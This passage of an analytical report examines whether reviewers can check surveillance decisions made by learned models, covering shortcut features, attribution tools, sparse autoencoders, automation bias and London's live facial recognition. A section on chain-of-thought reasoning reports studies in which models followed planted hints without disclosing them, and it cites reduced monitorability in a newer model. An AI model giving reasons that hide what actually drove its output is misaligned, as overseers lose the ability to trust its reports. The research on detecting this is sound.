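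The new network classified 63.3% of these correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. In a harsher version, each category had a fixed replacement, so all dogs were labeled as cats, for example. A network that learned from the visible shapes would then call every dog in the test a cat, but the new network still classified 43.7% of the images correctly. This is better evidence than the first result, because visible features could only lower the score here, while small traces of them may have raised it in the first version. The faint pixel patterns must have carried real information about the categories. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that as long as models use such patterns, no explanation can be both faithful to the model and meaningful to people.

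Later work indicates that "imperceptible" is too strong a word for some of these patterns. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some of the faint patterns are tied to visible ones and may be easier to interpret than they look, while others are artefacts of the dataset. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer would give to images made to fool it. They did better than chance on most of the images. But a reviewer who vaguely senses why a computer might have said "cat" is still far from confirming that a stated condition was met.

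Other patterns are easy to see once somebody points them out, but nobody would accept them as reasons. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on the usual tests but fails when conditions change. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the shapes appeared in other positions, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned the positions.

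At least three rules fitted the training pictures: one based on shape, one on position, and one on the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Geirhos and colleagues point out that no test on similar pictures can distinguish these rules. They also describe a model that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did much worse on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because rates differed between hospitals.

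A radiologist who knew that the score depended on the token in the corner of the film could immediately reject it as a reason. But the radiologist checks the model's answer by looking at the lungs for signs of pneumonia, and this does not reveal that the model relied on the token.

Recent studies have found shortcuts in models much closer to surveillance. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for searching or sorting. They photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Each search used one photograph to find the other one of the same object or scene. The encoders did worse when the rest of the collection came from the same type of camera as the search photograph, and one with a nearly perfect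 success rate could fall below 85%. A police officer who searches seized pictures for a particular room may get a different room first because a similar camera took both photographs. The officer would notice that the room was wrong but could not see the camera trace that caused the error.

Encrypted internet traffic is harder still to review, because nobody can read the content. Classifiers use the visible parts of data packets to infer which app or service produced them, or whether they come from malicious software. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut in Generalization*, split such data so that no computer started connections in both the training set and the test set. On a dataset of ordinary and VPN traffic, the YaTC model's score, which combines precision and recall on a 100-point scale, fell from 78.3 to 23.2. On a malware dataset, it fell from 99.1 to 75.2.

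The new split may have made the test harder in other ways too, but a second experiment separates the causes better. When Yu and colleagues raised the share of sender addresses common to both sets from none to all, accuracy rose by 32 to 33 points. With addresses and similar identifiers hidden from the model, it rose by only about 8. Much of the apparent accuracy therefore came from recognising whose traffic it was. In *Bias in the Shadows*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) similarly describe models that identified mobile apps by the time stamps that devices attach to their packets. This works in a particular dataset but fails when devices randomise the stamps or switch them off.

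Some patterns of this kind also predict well outside the laboratory, and it is less obvious how a reviewer should treat them. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* asks whether people would use such patterns in their own judgements if they could recognise them. A reliable pattern that nobody can name may be good enough for choosing which records to open, but if an office freezes an account because of one, the account holder has no way to dispute the reason.

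### Retraining changes the features

If somebody changes "24 hours" to "48 hours" in a passenger rule that an authority has already approved, the authority can compare the two versions, see that only one number has changed, and keep its judgement about cash payments. But when an agency retrains a model, nearly every weight may change.

The function from the deposit example shows why this matters even when the scores stay the same. One network computed it with a unit that counted the facts and a unit that responded to both together. A second network can use these units instead:

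- Unit 1 takes x1 − x2, and replaces a negative result with zero.
- Unit 2 takes x2 − x1, and replaces a negative result with zero.

The score is the sum of the two. For all four kinds of deposit it equals the first network's score, but the features are different. Unit 1 now responds to ordinary customers who pay in far from home, and unit 2 to traders who pay in near home. Training could produce either network, depending on the arbitrary weights it starts from. If an auditor spent a week establishing what unit 1 does in the first network, that work would not apply to the second.

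New training data can also change what a model relies on. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) trained the same type of network on 22 recompressed versions of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In one version, the compression was unrelated to the category. In the others, the researchers gave each category its own compression setting and applied it to a growing share of that category's pictures. The stronger the link, the more the compression influenced the network's answers. The network also came to encode other traces more strongly, such as the make of the camera, although only the compression had changed.

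An agency could produce such a link by accident. Suppose police seize a large batch of illegal images, and their software compresses every file the same way when copying it. If these images go into the next training set as positive examples, the next version of the classifier may give higher scores to anything with that compression, including holiday photographs. The training images and their labels would all be correct, so an auditor who checked them by eye would find nothing wrong.

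Stojnić and colleagues created the strong links deliberately and measured reliance over many images. They showed that a model's features follow incidental properties of the data, but did not estimate how much those features would change in a routine monthly update. Ilyas and colleagues observed that alterations made to fool one network often fool others trained separately, which suggests that networks tend to learn some of the same faint patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates these shared patterns from what it calls adversarial bugs, which are blind spots specific to one set of weights. An auditor might therefore expect some features to survive an update and others to vanish, but would have to examine the new model to find out which. Even equally accurate versions can produce different results for the same person.

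Some systems update themselves on new data while in use. In her article on passenger data, *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Janneke Gerards warns that continuous updating makes it very easy to lose track of how the model works, though she accepts that a model that could not adapt would soon lose its relevance. As with the passenger rule, an auditor could reproduce an old result only with the version in use at the time.

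### A semantic search, worked by hand

These difficulties come together in semantic search, the method that compares a query with messages by their embeddings, or lists of numbers. A common measure is cosine similarity:

similarity = (q1·m1 + q2·m2 + q3·m3) / (length of q × length of m)

Here q is the query's list, m is the message's list, and the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squares. The similarity is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose an analyst searches for "boat on Friday", the model turns this into (2, 1, 2), and the system selects every message with a similarity of at least 0.70. The length of the query is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3.

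| Message | Embedding | Similarity | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The vessel sails at the end of the week." | (1, 2, 2) | 8 / (3 × 3) = 0.89 | Yes |
| "Ferry booked, be there by six." | (0, 1, 2) | 5 / (3 × 2.24) = 0.75 | Yes |
| "We cross on Friday." | (2, 1, 0) | 5 / (3 × 2.24) = 0.75 | Yes |
| "Send the money before Friday." | (2, 2, −1) | 4 / (3 × 3) = 0.44 | No |
| "The boat show was dull." | (−2, 1, 2) | 1 / (3 × 3) = 0.11 | No |

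This search finds the message about the vessel, which the keyword search missed. A reviewer can repeat the arithmetic and get 0.89 again, but can't identify any single number as the condition the message met. A high first number is neither necessary nor sufficient, because the system selected the ferry message, which has a zero there, and rejected the message about money, which has the same first number as the query. The same is true of the third number, since the message about crossing has a zero there and passes, while the boat show message matches the query and fails. The boat show message also matches the query's second number, and a message at (1, 0, 1), with a zero in second place, would score 0.94.

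The system follows an exact rule, selecting every message for which the formula gives at least 0.70. But the rule depends on how three numbers relate to each other, and none of them stands for "boat" or "Friday". A retrained model could turn every list (a, b, c) into (−b, a, c). The query would become (−1, 2, 2) and the first message (−2, 1, 2), but their similarity would still be 0.89, and every other similarity would also stay the same.

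Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and many of them are dispensable. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) reports a finding by Takeshita and colleagues that randomly deleting up to half of the numbers only slightly worsens retrieval. The effect varies by model. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that keeping only 128 numbers lowered the performance of an embedding model called gte-Qwen2 by about 0.8 points, and that of E5-large by about 13 points. Those 128 numbers were 3.6% of the total for gte-Qwen2 and 12.5% for E5-large. Conditions in a written rule are not dispensable in this way. If the three habits in the passenger rule were unrelated, deleting the cash condition would increase the number of innocent matches fiftyfold.

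The similarity value is also ambiguous. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) notes that a high value may reflect similar meaning, a related topic, relevance to the query or shared words, and that these are hard to tell apart. When the search runs on data collected under Section 702, a reviewer can at least read why the analyst made it. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* explains that the agencies' rules require a recorded justification based on facts. But only the number 0.89 connects that justification to the message. If a message about the same trip scored 0.69, nobody would see it, and nobody could say which condition it had failed.

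### Readable and unreadable criteria

People who have maintained a large set of written rules may object that these can be hard to check too. A bank's fraud department can easily accumulate 4,000 rules over fifteen years, including exceptions to exceptions, by which time most of the people who wrote them have left. An agency might also write a scheme that gives points for 300 criteria and selects anyone with more than 40 points. Nobody could predict whom it would select, even though humans wrote every line. Gerards makes a related point about air passengers, doubting that profiling by humans would be more transparent than profiling by algorithm.

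Some learned models, on the other hand, are short. The office could instruct a training procedure to use at most three questions, and the procedure might return this:

1. Is the cash deposit over €9,000?
2. Is the account less than thirty days old?
3. Did the customer open more than two other accounts this year?

The model selects the deposit if all three answers are yes. It learned the questions and the limits from 200,000 old deposits, and no human wrote them. A reviewer can still check a hit as quickly as with the passenger rule, and can argue about whether the third question is fair.

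The objection is right, so what matters to a reviewer is whether the criteria are readable, wherever they came from. A criterion is readable if two people with the same record would agree on whether it applies and could debate whether it is a good ground for suspicion. Wang and colleagues note that explanations from supposedly interpretable models are often no easier to understand. For example, a random forest combines the votes of many small decision trees, and hardly anyone can follow the combined vote of 500 trees, even though each tree is easy to read.

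Readability also has degrees, and a system can be readable for one hit without being readable as a whole. If one of the bank's 4,000 rules selects a payment, the computer can show the reviewer that rule, and the reviewer can check its few conditions without knowing the other 3,999. The scheme with 300 criteria is harder to read because a person can reach 40 points in a huge number of ways. Each contribution still has a name, so the reviewer can see that six points came from a cash payment and ask whether that was too many. With a large neural network, the reviewer has neither a rule that selected the hit nor named contributions that add up to the score.

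The distinction between written and learned criteria is still a useful rough guide, because most written rules in surveillance are short enough to read and most powerful learned models are not. But an overseer should not rely on it alone. If an agency assures the overseer that it uses only rules written by people, the overseer still has to ask what a reviewer can read when checking a single hit.

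## Can explanation tools make a single decision checkable?

When a reviewer cannot read a model's criteria, the agency can add a tool that explains each score. For the €9,400 deposit that scored 0.87, the tool might return a chart of influential fields, a change that would have lowered the score, or a paragraph in plain English. The reviewer can judge the reason for the selection only if the explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes what the model computed. To judge the conclusion, they need facts about the deposit that they can look up. Developers have mostly worked on faithfulness, but people in experiments seem to benefit more from facts they can look up.

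### Attributions

An attribution method gives each input in an item a number meant to show how much that input contributed to the model's score. LIME, a well-known method from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), makes many altered copies of the item, runs the model on each copy, fits a weighted sum to the scores, and gives the weights as the explanation.

The interaction function for deposits gives 1 when exactly one of its two facts holds. A trader's deposit (x2 = 1) made far from home (x1 = 1) therefore scores 0, and changing either fact would raise the score to 1. If LIME uses only that deposit and the copies that differ from it in one fact, it finds the sum 2 − x1 − x2, which fits all three scores exactly and correctly gives each fact a weight of −1. But if LIME gives all four kinds of deposit equal weight, the best fit is a constant 0.5 and both facts get a weight of zero. A setting for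 how far the copies may stray therefore determines whether both facts appear to matter or neither does. The copies are usually a random sample, so two runs can also differ. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook such uncertainty.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the tool SHAP on Shapley values, an idea from game theory. The calculation starts from a baseline, which is an item for comparison. It switches the inputs one at a time from the baseline's values to the item's values, and records how much the score changes at each switch. It does this for every possible order and averages the changes. For the trader far from home, with an ordinary customer near home as the baseline, the changes are these:

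| Order of switching | Change from distance | Change from being a trader |
|---|---|---|
| Distance first | +1 | −1 |
| Trader first | −1 | +1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0 | 0 |

The two values are calculated correctly and add up to the difference between the deposit's score and the baseline's, which is also zero. But an analyst who takes a zero to mean that a fact made no difference will be wrong about both facts.

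The choice of baseline matters just as much when the deposit is a hit. An ordinary customer who pays in far from home scores 1, and the Shapley values for that one score can be any of these:

| Baseline | Distance | Not being a trader |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer, near home | 1 | 0 |
| Trader, far from home | 0 | 1 |
| Trader, near home | 0 | 0 |

The model and the deposit are the same in every row. SHAP usually averages over the training data, so the stated reason for flagging this customer would depend on how many of the bank's customers were traders.

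Larger models can have the same problem. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives functions in which an input that matters to the prediction has a Shapley value of zero and an irrelevant input has a nonzero value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such functions exist for arbitrarily large numbers of yes-or-no inputs. These functions were constructed for the proofs, so they do not show how often the problem occurs in models that agencies use.

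*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a broader limit for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the item's score and the baseline's average score. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the attribution it would get on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two common methods, have both properties.

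Completeness is part of the problem because it fixes the sum of the attributions, however the score behaves near the input. Suppose a model uses only the amount, and scores €9,400 at 0.87 and a baseline of €1,000 at 0.10. Any complete method must give the amount an attribution of 0.77, the difference between the two scores. The score might still be rising at €9,400, or it might have peaked at €9,200 and be falling. The attribution is 0.77 in both cases, so the analyst can't tell from it whether a slightly larger deposit would have been scored as more or less suspicious.

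Bilodeau and colleagues showed that for any attribution and any behaviour of the score near the item, a sufficiently flexible model exists that has both. Suppose somebody uses the attribution to decide whether a score is rising or falling. Let specificity be their chance of being right when it is rising, and sensitivity their chance of being right when it is falling, each in the worst case over all such models. Then:

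specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so no use of the attribution is guaranteed to do better. The theorem covers continuous inputs such as amounts, though the researchers expect the same for inputs with many separate values. The theorem does not mean that attributions are always wrong, and they work well for a model that is a plain weighted sum.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether attributions work better on real models than in the worst case. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, then used attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. LIME and simpler methods could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was comparable to guessing. People do rely on attributions in practice.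 Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical-trial study that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival.

For images, attributions usually appear as a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered. In an early test, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. A map that describes what the network learned should change a great deal. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test. With Integrated Gradients, a bird was still recognisable on the map after the researchers had randomised several layers, so a viewer could easily have believed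 that the network still worked.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of this test depends on the task and the images, and that Guided Backpropagation passes a modified version. The original failures are therefore less conclusive than they seemed. Passing is also weak evidence, because it shows only that the map depends on the model's weights. A map that highlights a lung still doesn't show which feature of the lung raised the score.

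### Running the model on a changed record

A counterfactual explanation describes an altered version of the item that would have had a different outcome. For example, the deposit would have scored 0.74, below the threshold of 0.80, if the account had been 60 days old. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, proposed giving such explanations to the people affected.

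The reviewer can verify the statement exactly by changing the account's age and running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach for answering specific questions about a model, and they used it to evaluate attributions. To find the true effect of an input, they made 20 copies of an item, varied that input by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and examined the outputs.

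Changing one input and scoring the case again can also expose a bad reason. If changing only the postcode lowers the deposit's score from 0.87 to 0.55, the analyst knows the postcode was decisive for this hit.

The weakness is in choosing what to change, because a record can have hundreds of inputs and several different changes may each bring the score below the threshold. If a tool reports only the account's age, the analyst won't know that changing the postcode would also have lowered the score enough. Some altered records also describe impossible people, such as a 19-year-old who has had an account for thirty years, and the model's score for such a record means little. With photographs, an imperceptible change to a few pixels may be enough to flip the result, but knowing this doesn't help a reviewer.

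### Looking at activations

Other tools take in activations, the values that a network's units have while it processes one item. A sparse autoencoder is a second learned model that tries to separate the patterns mixed together in those values. As *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) describes, an encoder turns the activations into a much longer list of feature values, the tool keeps only the few largest, and a decoder uses them to rebuild the original activations.

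In the earlier example of superposition, two units stored a message with a city name and a date as (0.5, 0.87). A good sparse autoencoder would return 1 for "city name", 1 for "date" and 0 for "personal name". The labels have to come from outside the autoencoder, usually from a person or a language model that reads the items on which each feature is most active.

A reviewer can test whether the list of features leaves out anything important by feeding the activations rebuilt from it into the rest of the network and comparing the output with the original. If the deposit's score drops from 0.87 to 0.52, the listed features cannot account for the decision. If the score stays at 0.87, the features carry enough information to reproduce it, but they may not be the patterns the model uses.

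In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether sparse autoencoders could recover known features from artificial data. They mixed 3,200 features into lists of 100 numbers, with about 20 features active at a time and some much rarer than others. All four autoencoder designs rebuilt the data fairly well, accounting for about 71% of its variation. Three of them recovered 7–9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%, almost all of them the most common ones. An agency that searches for rare crimes would probably care most about the patterns that such a tool misses.

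The researchers also trained autoencoders on the activations of real language models and compared them with versions in which some parts stayed at or near random values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 on an automated measure of interpretability, and the fully trained ones scored 0.90. When the researchers edited features to change the model's behaviour, the partly random versions scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. A feature with a sensible label is therefore poor evidence that the model has learned a matching pattern. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that equally good autoencoders can find different features, so two auditors could get different lists of features for the same hit.

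A probe is simpler. It takes in the same activations and returns a score for one property chosen in advance, such as whether the customer is a trader. People train it on examples whose answers they know. If the probe works, the reviewer can conclude that the activations contain information about that property, but the rest of the network might not use it.

A probe can also mislead when it fails. One of the two networks that computed the interaction function has a unit that counts how many of the facts hold and a unit that is active only when both hold. These units have the values (1, 0) both for an ordinary customer far from home and for a trader near home, so no probe on them can tell the two customers apart, although being a trader reverses the effect of distance on the score. The other network gives identical scores, but its units have the values (1, 0) and (0, 1) for these customers,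 which a probe separates easily. To find out whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the output changes.

### Reasons that a language model writes

A language model can write reasons for its own output, either after answering or as step-by-step text before the answer, known as a chain of thought. Suppose it flags a message and writes that "the sender mentions a boat on Friday and avoids naming the port". A reviewer can check both claims against the message, but can't tell whether the model flagged it for those reasons or for another, such as the sender's dialect.

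Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by planting a hint in the prompt that suggests a particular answer. If the model then switches to that answer, its reasoning should mention the hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which models frequently followed hints without mentioning them. It also reports that reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs the written steps to do the task, and that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. Written reasoning may therefore be better evidence for a difficult calculation than for a quick judgement about a message. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes research that also found frequent unfaithfulness without planted hints.

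*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines a model's written reasoning as sufficient if it contains the information needed for the answer, and necessary if the model relies on it. A model can get its answer directly from the prompt and also write a sufficient argument for it, so a reviewer reading the text can judge whether the reasoning is sufficient but not whether it is necessary.

Testing whether a stated reason matters requires running the model again. *Position* (2026) describes changing the factors presented as decisive in the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. The reviewer could delete the reference to the boat and see whether the model still flags the message. If it does, the boat was not decisive. Otherwise, the boat mattered, but so may something left out of the stated reasoning. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*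 (2026) tries to detect unfaithful reasoning by comparing the text with the model's internal states. Even if such a detector worked well, the reviewer would have another computed signal to interpret.

Newer models will not necessarily be easier to check. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that monitorability had decreased in GPT-6 Astra, then its newest model. Monitorability is roughly how well others can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

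### Do explanations help people find wrong outputs?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) collects 29 results from experiments in which an AI system recommended an answer, with an explanation, and a person made the final decision. In 21 of them, there was no complementary performance, meaning the person and the system together did not do better than either did alone. The other eight showed complementary performance, but in three of those, people did as well with only the recommendation and a confidence score. In the remaining five, the explanation seems to have helped.

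According to Fok and Weld, the explanation enabled people to verify the answer in all five and in none of the other 24. In one of the five, people had to say whether a maze had a way through. Solving a maze takes a long search, but if the system draws a path, a person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. This check doesn't depend on how the system found the path, so the explanation need not be faithful. If the system answers that there is no way through, it has no path to draw, and if the path it draws is wrong, a different one may still exist.

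The split is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations enabled verification, and the tasks also differed in other ways. But it fits the surveillance cases well. For the €9,400 deposit, a list of the holder's six other new accounts, with dates and amounts, works like the path through the maze, because the analyst can look up each account. A chart that attributes 31% of the decision to account age gives the analyst nothing to look up. One of the studies in which explanations failed to produce complementary performance was about fraud detection. If the suspicion is about what somebody intends to do next month, there may be nothing checkable for any tool to show.

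In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked participants to estimate apartment prices with the help of a simple model. The model used either few or many inputs, and participants either saw how it calculated the price or did not. Those who saw a calculation with few inputs were better at predicting the model's estimate, but no better at deciding when to follow it. Participants who saw the calculation were also worse at noticing large mistakes, perhaps because they had more to take in.

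In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge whether reviews were positive and answer logical reasoning questions with help from an AI system. They chose tasks at which people and the system were about equally good, so that each could correct the other. People working with the system did better than either did alone, but adding explanations to the system's confidence score did not improve their results further. Explanations made participants more likely to accept a recommendation, whether or not the recommendation was correct.

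Those experiments predate programs that carry out long tasks on the web and leave a record of dozens of steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check such a record, each with twelve participants, all employees of a large technology firm. In the first study, one participant accepted a pizza order because the program's log listed three added items, although the basket contained only two of them.

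In the second study, participants used three kinds of summary to judge finished tasks. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the program's steps and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, which may explain some of the gap. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the process had looked reasonable.

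The third study compared the existing display with a new one that linked each requirement to the relevant step and screenshot. Each participant judged two correct and two incorrect answers with each display.

| | Existing display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average confidence (1–7) | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

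The accuracies correspond to 35 correct judgements out of 48 with the existing display and 37 with the new one. The whole difference is that participants rejected two fewer right answers with the new display. Going by the figures, they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, but were more confident in doing so with the new one. Twelve people are too few to rule out a real improvement in accuracy, and the confidence figures are also uncertain. Still, an agency that judged the new display by its reviewers' confidence would have considered it a success.

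### Models that are readable by construction

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues that agencies should use readable models for important decisions. Her article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) points out that a separate explanation cannot match the model completely. If it did, the agency could use the explanation and discard the model. So the explanation must be wrong for some items, and the reviewer doesn't know which.

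A readable model can be more capable than a list of three questions. A GA2M, for example, adds up a separate effect for each input and for selected pairs of inputs. It can represent the interaction function exactly, with +1 for a deposit far from home, +1 for a trader, and −2 when both are true. For the trader far from home, the reviewer can see from 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 why the two facts cancel out, whereas the Shapley values were both zero. The method works less well if the model must include combinations of three or more inputs, or so many pairs that nobody can read them all.

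Lundberg and Lee express the usual view that the most accurate models for large datasets are often ones that even experts struggle to interpret. Rudin disputes this for tables of meaningful facts, such as age or number of previous payments, where she finds that simple and complex models often perform about equally well. In her best-known example, a short learned rule that uses only age, sex and number of previous offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. This is good evidence against assuming that interpretable models are much less accurate, but reoffending is hard to predict by any method, so a complex model had little room to do better. Bank deposits and passenger records are also tables of this kind, but launderers and smugglers try to look ordinary, so more complicated patterns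 may be more useful for detecting them.

The case for readable models is weaker for photographs, sound and free text. A single pixel means nothing on its own, so the model has to learn its own features before anyone can combine them in a readable way. Rudin and colleagues built a classifier that compares parts of a photograph with parts of training pictures, and reported accuracy close to that of ordinary networks at recognising bird species. A reviewer can see which pictures the network matched, but the learned features still determine what counts as similar. In one test in Fok and Weld's collection, explanations of this type did not lead to complementary performance. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes a classifier designed to map how much each patch of an image contributed. The maps changed considerably when the researchers randomised the network's weights, so they do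 depend on what it learned. A reviewer would know where the evidence was in the picture, but would still have to work out what the network had found there.

An agency can use its own data to measure how many more relevant records it would miss with a readable model than with a complex one. It trains both models on the same past cases, sets the thresholds so that both select the same number of records, and counts the relevant ones each finds. If the complex model finds 90 out of 100 and the readable one 86, the agency would lose four relevant records but gain a reason that a reviewer can check for every hit. If the readable model finds only 40, the agency may reasonably prefer the complex one and have its reviewers look for independent grounds instead.

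## How well do human reviewers catch a model's errors?

An agency that keeps a complex model because it finds more relevant records depends on its reviewers to catch the model's mistakes. How well they can do this depends largely on what the model's output is about. If a camera system identifies a man as a wanted burglar, an officer can compare his face with the photograph or ask for his passport. If a program gives a defendant a 60% chance of committing a crime before trial, the reviewer has nothing to compare the score with, because any such crime would be in the future.

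A wrong prediction is hard to discover later. If a judge detains a defendant, for example, nobody finds out what the defendant would have done if released. Reviewers of predictions therefore get few chances to learn from their errors.

### Comparing two faces

Comparing photographs of strangers is much harder than recognising friends. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) asked Australian passport officers to compare photos with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photos that showed somebody else. In a separate comparison, students were about as accurate as officers. Some officers did very well, but this was unrelated to their training or length of service.

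Reviewing a face recognition system's results can be hard. When somebody applies for an Australian passport, software searches existing passport photographs for the most similar faces and shows a member of staff a list of candidates. If one of them is the applicant under another name, the application may be fraudulent. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people on such lists in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*. Participants made errors on more than half of the adult faces they were supposed to find, and on more than 60% of the children's faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, but specialist facial examiners were more accurate than both groups by about 20 percentage points.

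The lists are difficult partly because the software shows reviewers only the few strangers out of thousands who look most like the applicant. Better software may therefore leave reviewers with fewer wrong candidates, but those candidates may be harder to reject.

*Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018) cites laboratory studies in which people matching faces had error rates of up to 20%, even with good photographs, and others in which people got worse at spotting mismatches during long sessions or under time pressure. Reviewers also tend to be influenced by the machine's answer. In the paper's own experiments, participants saw pairs of faces already labelled as the same person or different people, and they made more mistakes when the label was wrong. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking it properly.

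Incorrect suggestions from a model can greatly reduce even experts' accuracy. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues told radiologists that an AI system had suggested a rating for each breast scan. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy among the most experienced fell from about 82% to under 50%.

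Reviewers also overrule models that are right. In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (2023), Daniel Carragher and Peter Hancock gave participants the answers of a simulated, highly accurate face recognition system. The participants were more accurate with this help than without it, but less accurate than the system alone, because they overruled some of its correct answers.

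### Live face recognition in London

London's Metropolitan Police uses software that compares the faces of passers-by with photographs on a watchlist. When the similarity reaches a threshold, the software alerts officers, who decide whether to stop the person. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray observed six early trials for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019). Officers considered 42 matches, rejected 16 as not credible, lost four people in the crowd, and stopped the other 22. Their review removed some errors, but 14 of the 22 stops, nearly two thirds, were of the wrong person.

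The system now produces far fewer false matches. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists every deployment from January to 16 October. Its rows add up to about 2,880 alerts, of which the police marked 17 as false, or about one in 170. The police made about 1,500 arrests, and about 1,050 alerts led to no action. These totals are approximate because some rows contain inconsistent figures. The totals are good evidence that the alerts have become more accurate, but not that officers have become better at comparing faces, since officers now see so few wrong matches.

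The record lists all 17 false alerts as "confirmed" without defining the word. An officer might have rejected the match on a screen, or stopped someone and learned from an identity document that he was the wrong man. Checking a document is much more reliable than taking a second look at a face, but it requires police to stop an innocent person. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports that police detained Shaun Thompson, a community worker, in 2024 after the system misidentified him. In The Straits Times' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty*, the force's head of live face recognition, Lindsey Chiswick, says that no false alert has ever led to an arrest. Her statement does not cover people whom officers stopped and then released.

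The force's published error rate can also mislead a reviewer, because it divides false alerts by the number of faces scanned, not the number of alerts. On 9 January in Croydon, the cameras scanned 7,720 faces and produced nine alerts, one of them false. The record gives a false alert rate of 0.01%, but the rate among alerts was one in nine. BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* gives a rate of 0.0003%, also based on all faces scanned, which numbered more than three million in the year to September 2025. Deployments that year produced ten false alerts and led to 962 arrests, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025).

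Eight of those ten false alerts involved black people. The force called the imbalance statistically insignificant, citing the very small sample. Whether it was right depends on what share of the people scanned were black. If half were, and the software was equally likely to misidentify anyone, eight or more of ten false alerts would involve black people about 5% of the time. If fewer than half were, the probability would be lower. Ten cases are too few to measure the size of any bias, but they give little reason to think there is none.

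Facial recognition alerts that are reliable in one place may not be reliable in another. Fixed cameras in Croydon scanned 470,000 people in six months and contributed to 173 arrests, with one false alert. A British Transport Police pilot at London stations scanned more than 330,000 faces and produced one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Big Brother Watch campaigns against the technology and was relaying a newspaper report. Still, an officer who had learned to trust alerts in Croydon would have been wrong to trust the only alert at the stations.

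An officer can also confirm a match without finding grounds for an arrest. During a deployment that The Straits Times describes, officers briefly questioned a man and let him go. The alert concerned court-imposed restrictions on him, and there was no warrant for his arrest.

### Camera alerts at the Paris Olympics

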